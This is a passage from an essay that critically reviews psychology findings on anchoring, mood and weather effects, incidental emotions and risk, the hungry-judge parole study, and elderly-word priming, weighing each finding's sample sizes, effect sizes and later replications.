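*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether anchors affect what people will pay. In the study, 55 MBA students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. They first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay.

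The purchases were real. A random device decided which of the two answers would count. If the second counted, the device also drew a price, and the student bought the product at that price unless it exceeded their stated maximum. Under this rule, nobody gains by stating more or less than the product is worth to them.

Students whose digits were above the median offered between 57% and 107% more, depending on the product, than those whose digits were below it. For the keyboard, the fifth of the class with the lowest digits offered $16 on average and the fifth with the highest offered $56. Nearly everyone still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The title of Ariely and colleagues' paper refers to this pattern, in which people were consistent about which product was worth more but the level of their prices was largely arbitrary.

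The digits didn't come from a spin or a draw, but Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec later called the social security number "essentially random" in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*. The students also knew where the number came from, so they were very unlikely to have taken it for advice on the price of wine. This was a much better test of an uninformative anchor than the Tucson study.

The study was also small, with about 11 people in each fifth of the class. The correlation between digits and offers was about .33 for each of the two wines, and with 55 students the 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from about .07 to .55. The same 55 students priced all six products, so the six results are not independent. A few students with high digits and a taste for expensive gadgets would have pushed up several of the figures at once.

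In a second, larger experiment, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology an unpleasant 30-second tone through headphones. They asked some, hypothetically, whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, asked others the same question about 50 cents, and offered the rest no price. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group offered no price. If the groups were the same size, the published test statistic implies a d of about 0.9 between the 10-cent and 50-cent groups.

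However, the experimenters chose those two prices, and some participants may have taken them for the going rate. The high group's average was above the 50 cents mentioned, which is odd if the number only pulled people's answers from 44 cents toward 50. Perhaps they accepted 50 cents as a fair price for 30 seconds and charged more for the longer tone.

### Loaded dice

Experiments in Germany tested judges and lawyers. In a 2001 study by Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler, trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience read a rape case file and a sentencing demand from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Mussweiler and colleagues report that the judges' sentences were almost eight months longer when the student demanded 34 months than when the student demanded 12. A student's opinion has almost no value as legal guidance, but a judge could still have supposed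 that someone had picked the figure for a reason.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, tried to rule out that possibility. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two of their experiments. In the first, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, then read a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. Participants were told that the demand was a random number and reflected no legal expertise. They said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then decided the sentence. Those who had read the higher demand gave longer sentences.

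Participants might not have believed the number was random, so in the next experiment they produced it themselves. They rolled a pair of dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, and wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. Participants again gave longer sentences after the higher number. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman reports averages of about five months after a 3 and eight months after a 9.

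Kahneman also describes the people who rolled the dice as judges with more than fifteen years on the bench. According to Englich, they were junior lawyers with some first experience of criminal courts, and the very experienced judges took part in the study with the computer science student. Beginners know less about the usual sentence for shoplifting and may be easier to sway, so the judges and prosecutors in the experiment with the announced random number are better evidence about experts. However, they had only the experimenters' word that the number was random.

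The experimenters asked the junior lawyers whether the demand set by the dice had been relevant to their decision, and 79% said it had not. Englich did not think the other 21% were necessarily admitting to bad legal reasoning. They answered after passing sentence, and some may have realised that the number had influenced them. Across the courtroom studies, experience did not reduce the effect. It made people more confident in their sentences, but their confidence was unrelated to how much the demand had influenced them.

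In German courts the prosecutor proposes a sentence before the defence does, and Englich suggested that courts should reconsider this order. In one experiment, defence lawyers who had heard a higher demand from the prosecutor recommended longer sentences for their own client, though none of them said they had intended to. In another, the defence spoke first and asked for one month, and the prosecutor's demand then had no detectable effect on the sentence.

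The dice experiment is weaker evidence of anchoring in real courtrooms than it appears. A real prosecutor knows the file and the usual penalties, so a judge who gives weight to the prosecutor's demand is using evidence. Englich also cites court records in which sentences closely followed prosecutors' demands, but that would happen without anchoring if prosecutors asked for more in worse cases.

### The view in 2006

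The index allows a rough comparison of these experiments. It is based on medians in the first two rows and averages in the rest. For the social security study, it also assumes that the digits averaged about 10 in the lowest fifth of the class and about 90 in the highest.

| What people estimated | Where the anchor came from | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| African share of UN members | a rigged wheel of fortune | 0.36 |
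| Length of the Mississippi | the experimenters' question | 0.62 |
| Value of a house (estate agents) | the listing price | 0.49 |
| Worth of six products (MBA students) | their own social security digits | about 0.14 for chocolates to 0.49 for the keyboard |
| Sentence for rape (judges) | a student playing the prosecutor | about 0.36 |
| Sentence for shoplifting (junior lawyers) | loaded dice | about 0.50 |

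The dice appear to have influenced lawyers as much as a real listing price influenced estate agents. This does not necessarily mean that people hardly distinguish between informative and uninformative numbers, because the experiments asked about different things, and people who have little idea of the answer are easier to influence. The samples were also so small that the difference between an index of 0.5 in one study and 0.36 in another may be due to chance.

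Psychologists at the time had few reservations about anchoring effects, which Mussweiler and colleagues counted "among the most robust and easily replicated findings in psychology". The effects also appeared in judgements about subjects that people cared about. Between 1985 and 1987 Plous surveyed more than 2,000 people about the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those first asked whether it was above or below 1% gave lower estimates than people who saw no number, and those asked about 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Knowing or worrying more about nuclear issues made no clear difference to the effect. In other studies, asking whether Gandhi had lived to more or less than 140 raised estimates of his age at death, and an anchor still had an effect a week later.

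Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in 1996 that the effect did not weaken when they offered a prize for the best estimate, or when they warned people about it and told them which way it would push their estimates. The result with prizes is less impressive than it sounds, because trying harder helps only people who have more knowledge to draw on, so a prize does not help someone who has no idea how long the Mississippi is. The result with warnings is stronger, although a person who knows that a number has pushed their estimate up still does not know by how much.

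Wilson's group also made the more ambitious claim that a number could influence people who had never compared it with anything. Some participants copied out five pages of numbers between 4,421 and 4,579, and others copied five pages of words. All then estimated how many students at the University of Virginia would get cancer in the next forty years. Those who had copied the numbers gave higher estimates. By 2005 Mussweiler and Englich had reported that people's estimates of a car's price shifted after they were shown numbers too briefly to notice them.

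Researchers of the period were confident in anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues advised teachers that 20 students would be enough to demonstrate it in a classroom. Such a small sample is less reckless here than it would be in the priming experiments of the time, because the demonstration has a within-subjects design, in which each student sees high anchors on some questions and low ones on others.

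## 1983 to 2026: moods that carry over into unrelated judgements

Feelings are often relevant to a judgement. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, imagine someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows them a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old who faces starvation. Distress at Rokia's situation is integral affect, a feeling caused by the thing being judged, and it is reasonable to consider it when deciding whether to donate. The pleasure of the ice cream and sunshine is incidental affect, because the person would have felt it without meeting the charity worker. Someone who gives more because of the sunshine makes much the same mistake as the lawyers who let a pair of dice influence their sentencing decisions.

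Experimenters separate the two by producing the feeling with one thing and then asking about another. They might show some people a sad film and others a nature documentary, then ask everyone what a set of pens is worth.

### Reading an answer off a mood

In the 1970s, a common explanation was that moods affect judgement through memory. Cheerful people recall cheerful events more easily, so they judge their lives more favourably when asked. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore doubted this. In *Mood as Information* (2003), their account of the research, they recall that things simply "felt" better on good days, without much selective remembering.

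Their alternative, the mood-as-information account, starts with a hard question, such as how satisfied a person is with their life. Instead of reviewing their whole life, the person asks themselves, usually without noticing, "How do I feel about this?" People assume by default that whatever comes to mind is relevant to what they are thinking about, so they take their current mood as their reaction to the question. Someone in a good mood therefore gives a favourable answer, and someone in a bad mood gives an unfavourable one. If something draws their attention to another cause of the mood, such as the rain, they stop treating the mood as relevant and the effect disappears.

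If bad moods affect judgement by bringing back bad memories, they should still do so after people learn that their surroundings are making them gloomy. If people instead use the mood as information, learning this should remove the effect. The mood-as-information account also implies that moods are more likely than emotions to mislead people. An emotion such as anger is about something in particular, so people usually know where it came from, while a bad mood often has no obvious source.

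*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) reports the two experiments that made the theory famous. In the first, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room. Schwarz and Clore said they were studying memory for sound and played some short piano sequences. They told some students that people often felt "depressed" and "kind of tense" in the room, told others that people often felt elated there, and told the rest nothing about how it might make them feel. While waiting for the supposed memory test, the students spent about 25 minutes describing a happy or sad event from their own lives, which put them in a matching mood. They then rated their satisfaction with life.

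Sad students were less satisfied with their lives than happy ones, unless they could attribute their mood to the room. Sad students in a room that supposedly made people elated gave even lower ratings. The design favoured the explanation that sad memories lower the ratings, because describing a sad event in detail is bound to bring such memories back. Yet the memories had little effect on students who had another explanation for their sadness.

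The experiment had six combinations of mood and story about the room, with only about ten students in each. The story made a difference only to the sad students. Schwarz and Clore explained this at the time by supposing that people look for explanations of bad moods more than of good ones. By 2003 they thought their original view of how moods direct people's attention had been "off the mark".

### Sunny days and rainy days

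The second experiment used the weather instead of the strange room. Schwarz and Clore took telephone numbers from the University of Illinois student directory. An interviewer called some students on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey spell, and others on rainy days well into a new period of cloud and rain. She pretended to be calling from out of town. She asked some students, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" She told others that the study was about weather and mood, and did not mention the weather to the rest. All 84 students rated their satisfaction with their lives from 1 to 10.

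When the interviewer did not mention the weather, students' ratings averaged 6.57 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days. When she did mention it, the gap disappeared because students called on rainy days gave higher ratings.

Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, calculated from the published test statistics that the standard deviation was about 1.69, which gives an effect size (d) of about 1.0. If the six groups were the same size, each had 14 students, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.4 to about 3 points. The original study therefore gave very little idea of how large the effect was.

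A less obvious weakness is that the weather varied between days, not between students. Anything else that differed between those few days, such as an approaching exam, would have affected everyone the interviewer called that day. The remark about the weather partly addresses this problem, because it would not have cheered up students who were worried about an exam, but the evidence for its effect comes from comparisons between groups of 14.

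### A million Americans

Several teams have since matched weather records to large surveys. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, used an Australian survey that interviews the same people every year, so they could compare each person's answers across years. They also knew roughly what the weather was like at each interview. People reported slightly higher satisfaction when there was more sunlight and slightly lower satisfaction when wind speed or air pressure was higher. Feddersen and colleagues describe the evidence for an effect of weather as robust, but Simonsohn says that with 90,000 observations the effect was "basically zero".

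These descriptions are compatible because a very large survey can detect effects far too small to matter. In the Australian data the standard deviation of life satisfaction was 1.52. If half of 90,000 answers came from sunny days and half from dull ones, a gap of 0.02 points, about an eightieth of the gap Schwarz and Clore reported, would be statistically significant.

Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless studied about a million Americans and found no effect of weather on life satisfaction. Feddersen and colleagues describe conflicting results from the other North American studies, with one finding that people were less satisfied on hotter days and another that they were more satisfied. None found anything close to the 1983 gap. In *Can sunshine make you happier?*, Dolan (2025) describes a very large Chinese dataset in which people were slightly more satisfied with their lives on sunnier days.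 Sunshine may well have a tiny effect on reported satisfaction.

Defenders of the original experiment can point out that the surveys were not close copies of it. Simonsohn checked three differences that might matter.

The first possible explanation is that Schwarz and Clore chose days on which the weather should have had an especially strong effect, while the surveys used ordinary days. The first sunny day of spring might affect people more than yet another sunny day in summer. But in the 1983 data, the students who stood out were the unhappy ones on rainy days, not the happy ones on the first sunny days. Those rainy days came several days into a wet spell, so they were like the days before them, as most survey days are. That comparison is shaky because each group had only 14 students, but Lucas and Lawless tested the idea directly and found that unseasonable weather, and weather that differed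 from that of recent days, had no larger effect.

The second difference is that the Australians had already answered many other questions before the one about life satisfaction, and might have attached their mood to one of those. Simonsohn replied that the Illinois students had been awake for hours when the phone rang, and had presumably already made plenty of judgements about their friends and classes. He conceded that the objection could still work if moods regain their influence over the course of a day but not within an interview, though this seems contrived.

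The third is that a national sample is more varied than a group of students, which could hide an effect. But the Australians' answers varied slightly less than the students', and comparing each person with themselves removed about half of the remaining variation.

The 1983 gap is also implausibly large. On the same scale, people who married in the past year and people who were widowed in the past year differ by about 1.5 points, which is less than the gap between sun and rain. The weather is supposed to affect satisfaction only by changing mood, and *The mysterious inefficacy of weather* (Yarkoni, 2015) reports that temperature, rain and humidity do not seem to change people's moods much. Even if people simply reported their current mood when asked about their lives, the weather could not affect their answers more than it affects their mood.

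### What is left of the theory

Simonsohn did not conclude that the mood-as-information account is wrong. Schwarz had pointed out to him that the 1983 study was about people mistaking the source of a mood, and that the surveys did not measure mood. If ordinary weather hardly affects mood, a weather survey cannot show how mood affects people's judgements.

A better test is to change people's moods directly. Yap and colleagues (2017), a team that included Lucas, did this in nine experiments with larger samples than the original laboratory study, and found small and inconsistent effects on life satisfaction. These results are stronger evidence against the theory than the surveys are, because the experiments tested the step from mood to judgement. Moods may still affect other judgements. Most people have thought about their lives before and may have a settled answer, so mood may have less influence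 on that answer than on a judgement about something unfamiliar.

The Australian data give some support to the theory's claim that people fall back on mood when a question is hard. Weather had almost no effect on people's satisfaction with nine specific things, such as their job, home or health, which Feddersen and colleagues assume are easier to judge than life as a whole. It also had less effect on people who had answered the survey several times before. The effect on overall life satisfaction was itself tiny, however.

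The theory's most distinctive prediction, that a remark about the weather removes the effect of mood, is also the hardest to test. Researchers have to compare the size of the effect with and without the remark, instead of comparing two averages. With 80% power, 100 people in each of two groups are enough to detect an effect of d = 0.4, but detecting its complete removal takes about 200 in each of four groups, or 800 in all. Both 1983 experiments had fewer than 100 people.

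The theory is also unusually hard to refute. If a mood has no effect, the theory's defenders can say that people may have noticed where it came from. Västfjäll and colleagues describe research in which people overcorrected for their mood, which shifted their judgements in the opposite direction. Because the theory allows for an effect, no effect and a reverse effect, experimenters need evidence other than the result to tell whether people noticed the cause of their mood.

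### Fear, anger and the perception of risk

In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky studied how moods affect people's sense of danger. They gave people newspaper-style stories, some of them about a death, and then asked them to estimate how many people die from various causes. Distressing stories raised the estimates for many causes of death, including ones unrelated to the story, while a happy story lowered the estimates. A general effect of mood explains this better than memory does, because remembering a story about a fire should mainly raise estimates of deaths from fire.

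In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that a feeling's effect on judgement depends on more than how pleasant it is. In their account, each emotion comes with its own appraisal, or way of interpreting events, which people carry over to unrelated situations. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but frightened people feel uncertain and powerless, so they see the world as more dangerous, while angry people feel certain and in control, so they see it as less dangerous. Lerner and Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, and angry people made optimistic estimates and risky choices. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites a later experiment in which angry participants took more risks in a gambling task than frightened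 ones did.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman, in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's experiments with 780 Americans online, following a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. Chambers (2024), who handled the review, summed up the results as "mixed evidence" for the theory. Those three experiments concern people's general tendency to be fearful or angry, not feelings the experimenters produced. Habitually fearful people may differ from others in many ways, and may have good reasons to expect bad outcomes. So even a perfect replication would have been weak evidence about incidental emotion.

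### Sadness, disgust and the price of a highlighter

Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004), in *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, tested whether emotions matter less when real money is at stake. The 199 participants, mostly students at Carnegie Mellon University, watched a four-minute film clip. One group saw a boy's mentor die in *The Champ*, another saw a man use a filthy toilet in *Trainspotting*, and the third saw fish at the Great Barrier Reef. The first two groups then wrote about how they would feel in the same situation, and the third wrote about their daily activities.

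In what seemed to be a separate study, half the participants owned a set of highlighter pens and chose between keeping it and swapping it for cash, for 28 amounts from $0.50 to $14. The other half did not own the set and chose between receiving it and receiving the same amounts of cash. The experimenters then picked one amount at random and carried out the participant's choice for it, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. People usually want more money to give up an object than they would accept in place of getting it, a gap economists call the endowment effect.

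Lerner and colleagues predicted that disgust would make people want to get rid of things and avoid acquiring new ones, which would lower both selling and buying prices. They expected sad people to want a change of circumstances, and so to sell what they had for less and pay more for something new. The results matched all these predictions. The published test statistics imply that disgust lowered selling prices with a d of about 0.84, and sadness with a d of about 0.72. Sadness also raised the price that non-owners put on the highlighters (d = 0.49), and sad non-owners valued the set more than sad owners did, which reverses the endowment effect. A general bad mood cannot explain this, because it would have lowered every price.

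The experiment was small for so many comparisons, with about 33 people in each of its six groups. Among people who had watched the fish, owners wanted $4.80 on average and non-owners valued the set at $3.70, but this gap was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the expected direction alone. The experiment could barely detect the endowment effect, which Lerner and colleagues describe as one of the most robust anomalies in economics, so its estimates of subtler effects must be rough. The result for sad non-owners was also borderline (p = .05).

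That last result became known as the "misery-is-not-miserly" effect. Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, tested it again with 111 students, a different sad film and a water bottle instead of highlighters. Students who saw the sad film valued the bottle at $6.42 on average, compared with $5.35 for those who saw a nature film (d = 0.40, p = .04). The researchers also gave half the students popcorn and a drink, expecting a treat to partly satisfy a sad person's desire for something new and so weaken the effect.

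| Average value put on the bottle | No popcorn | Popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Nature film | $5.61 | $5.06 |
| Sad film | $6.22 | $6.62 |

Most of the effect came from the students who had popcorn. Among those without it, the group closest to the 2004 experiment, the sad students valued the bottle only 61 cents more, a d of about 0.23. The difference between the popcorn and no-popcorn groups could easily be chance (p = .37), so the overall figure is the fairer one to quote, though the replication was not clear-cut.

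Garg and colleagues combined the 2004 and 2018 results in a meta-analysis, which gave an estimate of d = 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.77. Lerner was an author of both studies. The meta-analysis left out a 2008 study by Cynthia Cryder, Lerner and others that had also found the effect. A method that allows the true effect to differ between studies gave nearly the same estimate, but it was no longer significant (p = .07). If d really is 0.43, the 2004 comparison had about a 40% chance of succeeding and the 2018 one about a 60% chance, so both would succeed only about one time in four. Two successes are therefore weak evidence about the effect's size, though they are not suspicious in themselves. Garg and colleagues called for much larger replications, preferably in several laboratories at once.

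Winterich, Mittal and Morales reported in 2014 that disgusted people behave less ethically, but larger tests did not support this. In *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, Kugler, Noussair and Hatch repeated three of the original studies with 1,239 participants, using three ways of producing disgust and three measures of unethical behaviour, and found no effect in any of them. This shows that an emotion can be strong and easy to produce without affecting whatever people do next. It does not contradict the highlighter experiment, which tested pricing rather than cheating.

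### Ten film clips and 7,000 people

Most experiments on emotion and risk use Lerner and colleagues' basic method, in which participants watch a film clip and then make a choice about money. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023), a meta-analysis of such experiments, examines why their results varied so much.

Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, looked more closely at whether the emotion is responsible. They showed people a frightening scene from *The Shining*, news reports about the "mad cow disease" crisis of the 1990s, or fish at the Great Barrier Reef. Participants then said how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of a lottery ticket that paid £12 or nothing. Both the frightening scene and the news reports changed the valuations, but only among men.

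The scene from *The Shining* made people more afraid. But the participants who reported more fear did not value the lotteries differently from those who reported less, so fear was probably not the cause. Masters and colleagues had reason to look for a difference between men and women, because earlier studies had reported one. However, splitting a sample by gender makes false positives more likely, so a pattern that appears only in men needs a new test.

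The largest test is *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), a preregistered study of 7,000 people online. Participants took part in a risk task with real money. A control group did the task without watching anything, and five other groups first watched clips meant to produce one of the following:

- calm
- happiness
- fear and anxiety
- sadness
- a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust

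There were two clips for each, so the result did not depend on one film. A separate group, which did not do the risk task, rated the emotions the clips produced.

The clips had large effects on the emotions they were meant to produce but no detectable effect on risk-taking. People who watched pleasant clips took about as much risk as people who watched unpleasant ones, and neither differed significantly from the control group. If the 7,000 people were divided equally between the seven groups, a comparison of any two had 80% power to detect a d of about 0.13. The study would very probably have detected an effect as large as the one Garg and colleagues estimated for sadness and prices.

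This result is strong evidence against the broad claim that a passing emotion changes how much financial risk people take. It is weaker evidence against Lerner and Keltner, whose theory is about the contrast between fear and anger. The study combined anger with sadness and disgust, which under the theory should affect people differently, so their effects could have cancelled out. It also measured the risks people took, whereas Johnson and Tversky asked people how common various dangers were. People could see the world as more dangerous after a distressing story and still make the same bets.

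Effects on individual choices might also matter little in a market. In *Emotions and market activity*, Gotsman, Noussair and Qu ran experimental asset markets after showing the traders virtual-reality videos that changed their emotions. The videos did not affect prices, but market activity strongly affected how the traders felt afterwards. Gotsman and colleagues concluded that emotions and markets are correlated mainly because markets affect emotions. This cannot fully explain an older finding, cited by Lerner and colleagues, that stock returns are correlated with the weather, since share prices do not change the weather.

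### Parole before and after lunch

The best-known example from outside the laboratory involves hunger or tiredness rather than mood. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after the break.

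Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions wears judges down, so they fall back on the easier option of leaving a prisoner where he is. They did not measure hunger, tiredness or mood, and could not tell whether food or rest made the difference. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman presented the study as a disturbing example of judges who were tired and hungry.

This reading requires that cases late in a session were no weaker than those early in it. Danziger and colleagues believed that the order was effectively arbitrary. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that it was not. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and within each prison they usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with about 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. So the judges would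 have refused more people late in a session even if the judges were never hungry.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Lawyers probably can't explain the whole pattern anyway, because going from all prisoners represented to none would lower the success rate only from 35% to 15%, while the observed rate fell from 65% to almost nothing.

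Andreas Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used a simulation to show how the rest of the drop could arise. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge with six minutes left before lunch, who can see from the file that the next case will probably need a long hearing, will sensibly leave it until after the break. The last cases before a break are therefore mostly quick ones, and quick ones are mostly refusals. Glöckner simulated judges who planned ahead in this way and whose decisions were not affected by hunger, and their rulings showed a drop of similar size. A detail of how Danziger and colleagues had analysed the data produced part of the drop even if the judges did not plan ahead.

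As with the weather study, the size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. The psychologist Daniël Lakens calculated in 2017 that the drop corresponds to a d of about 2, and argued that if hunger impaired people's thinking that much, everyone would notice the chaos just before lunch every day. Hunger may still have some influence on judges. Testing this would require a parole board to hear its cases in random order and decide in advance how many to hear before each break.

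## 1996 to 2012: priming with words and the first public failure to replicate

People in a bad mood can usually say so if asked. In the best-known priming experiment, the supposed influence was a list of related words in a language puzzle, and almost nobody noticed the connection. Psychologists have used "priming" for three different claims, some much better supported than others.

### Three meanings of priming

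Semantic priming is the oldest and best-established kind of priming. In the word-recognition task, which dates from the 1970s, people respond faster to "doctor" after "nurse" than after "paper". The related word usually appears only a fraction of a second before the response. The usual explanation, which *On the psychology of environmental preferences* sets out, is that memory resembles a web of linked concepts, and activating one partly activates its neighbours. In Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming*, a 2019 article first published in *Nature*, the journalist Tom Chivers describes semantic priming as "now well established".

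Trait priming studies test whether words people have recently encountered affect their impressions of others. Tory Higgins and colleagues (1977) had people remember words such as "adventurous" or "reckless" during a supposedly separate task, then read about a man who took risks. Their descriptions of him tended to match the words they had remembered. Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer (1979) had people make short sentences out of scrambled words. For some people 80% of the sentences described hostile acts, and for others only 20% did. Everyone then read about Donald, whose behaviour was open to interpretation (he made a waitress replace all the silverware because it was dirty). Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10.

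That is an enormous effect from a tiny study. Srull and Wyer divided 96 people into 24 groups of four. In 2016 Wyer acknowledged that the original article may have contained a statistical error. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 26 laboratories with 7,373 people, after Wyer had checked the procedure. They changed Donald's name to "Ronald" so that participants would not think of Donald Trump. They found a gap of 0.08 points, compared with 3 points in the original.

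Wyer had warned that lecture halls might be too distracting, since the original participants sat in groups of four to eight. In 2021, McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues therefore returned to laboratory rooms, with 29 teams, for *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*. A close copy of the experiment gave d = 0.09 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.22), and a version in which each team wrote its own materials gave d = 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15). An earlier meta-analysis had put priming's effect on judgements of other people at d = 0.35 (0.30 to 0.41). Both new intervals lie below the old one, so for this method at least, the published average was far too high. McCarthy and colleagues advised researchers to stop spending money on it.

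The boldest claim about priming is that a prime changes what people do afterwards, an effect called behavioural priming. Sherman and Rivers object that nobody has explained which actions count as behaviour, since pressing a key in a word task is also an action. The label is loose, but it fits the leading example, which measured how fast people walked.

### Walking to the lift

In *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) started from William James's idea that thinking about a movement makes a person slightly more likely to perform it. They argued that people use overlapping mental representations to recognise a kind of behaviour and to carry it out. So if reading about hostility makes people see hostility in others, it should also make them a little more hostile themselves.

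In their first experiment, 34 students at New York University unscrambled sentences containing rude words, polite words or neither, and then had to fetch the experimenter, who was busy talking to someone else. Those who had read rude words interrupted after 326 seconds on average, compared with 519 for neutral words and 558 for polite ones. The experimenters stopped the clock at ten minutes, and 21 of the 34 students never interrupted, so the result depends on the 13 who did.

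In the second and most famous experiment, 30 students each made four-word sentences from 30 sets of five words. For half the students, the sets included words associated with old age, such as *Florida*, *bingo*, *wrinkle* and *forgetful*. None of the words referred to slowness. The experimenter then thanked each student and mentioned that the elevator was down the hall. An assistant, who seemed to be waiting for a professor, used a hidden stopwatch to time the student's walk along 9.75 metres of corridor.

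Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds to walk down the corridor, and the others took 7.30 (d = 1.04). Bargh and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 30 students and got 8.20 and 7.23 seconds (d = 0.79). Publishing a direct replication was unusual at the time and made the finding look solid, although the second effect was only just above the d of 0.75 needed for significance in a study of that size.

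When the experimenters asked, no student thought the words had affected them. In a separate check, only one of 19 students noticed a connection with old age. Mood ratings from another 33 students ruled out the simpler explanation that gloomy words made people sad and therefore slow. If anything, those who had read the old-age words felt slightly better.

Bargh and colleagues knew that their results would remind readers of the stories about cinemas flashing pictures of Pepsi to sell drinks, which did not work. They explained the failure by saying that a picture of a bottle activates the idea of Pepsi, and the activation then has to spread one step further to reach buying or drinking. The walking experiment also needed an extra step, from old age to slowness, but Bargh and colleagues assumed that the whole stereotype, including slowness, becomes active at once. Later experiments cast doubt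 on this assumption. In *Automatic Activation of Age Stereotypes*, information about someone's age did not speed up people's processing of the matching stereotypes, even when they had to pay attention to the age.

### Weak results published as discoveries

Other researchers soon used the walking task. In *Elderly Priming*, an August 2026 post on the Replicability-Index blog, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reviewed their articles and focused on the most important comparison, between people who had received an old-age prime and people who had not. Most of the differences were small, and none of those published between 1998 and 2008 was statistically significant. The articles were still published as successes because each reported a condition that seemed to produce, remove or reverse the effect.

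Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues did this first, in *Seeing one thing and doing another* (1998). In two studies, people who had read old-age words walked only slightly more slowly than those who had read neutral ones. The researchers also asked some people to judge a particular old person, Princess Juliana, the Dutch Queen Mother. These people walked faster, as if comparing themselves with her had made them feel young. The abstract reports the faster walking but not the weak effect of the old-age words. In the article, Dijksterhuis and colleagues called the weak effect "somewhat surprising" and suggested that a judgement task between the words and the walk had removed most of it.

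Jay Hull and colleagues (2002) found slower walking only among people who were highly self-conscious. Joseph Cesario and colleagues (2006) used pictures instead of words. Schupp, Giannouli and Surendran write in *Florida Priming Effect* that people who liked the elderly slowed down after seeing pictures of them, as if to match their pace, while people who disliked the elderly sped up. Jeffries and Fazio (2008) reported that the effect depended on the rule people used to decide when to stop an anagram task.

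| Study | Old-age prime against control (d) | What made the difference, according to the article |
|---|---|---|
| Bargh and colleagues, 1996 | 1.04 and 0.79 | the old-age words |
| Dijksterhuis and colleagues, 1998 | 0.25 and 0.29 | judging a particular old person |
| Hull and colleagues, 2002 | 0.57 and 0.54 | being self-conscious |
| Cesario and colleagues, 2006 | 0.23 | liking or disliking the elderly |
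| Jeffries and Fazio, 2008 | −0.05 | the stopping rule for anagrams |

Any of these conditions could be real, but experimenters can always think of another trait or task that might matter, and checking several raises the risk of a false positive. The samples were also too small for reliable comparisons between kinds of people. Psychologists at the time paid more attention to whether a result was significant than to how big it was. By 2009, four articles had extended the 1996 finding without reproducing it.

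The results were mixed. Hull's differences were reasonably large but weren't statistically significant because there were so few participants. In 2011 Natalie Wyer reported slower walking (d = 0.70), the first convincing replication.

### Infrared beams in Brussels

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, saw two weaknesses in the original method. A person timing with a stopwatch makes mistakes, and the experimenter who handed out the puzzles might have known who had received the old-age words. They tested 120 students at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, twice as many as in the two 1996 studies combined. Two hidden infrared sensors timed the walk over the same 9.75 metres. Four experimenters, who did not know the original study, followed a strict script, and each puzzle stayed in an envelope until the student opened it.

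Students who had read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, a trivial difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval from about 0.7 seconds faster to 0.5 seconds slower, which excludes the full second of slowing reported in 1996. The upper limit corresponds to a d of about 0.3, so the experiment could not exclude an effect as weak as the one Dijksterhuis had found.

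Doyen and colleagues then tested whether the experimenters' beliefs could have produced the original result. They recruited fifty students and ten new experimenters, and spent an hour persuading half of the experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that the words would speed people up. The first person each experimenter tested was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters knew which puzzle each person had received. They were also told that the infrared equipment was unreliable, so they timed the walk with a stopwatch as well.

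| What the experimenter expected | Timing | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | infrared | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
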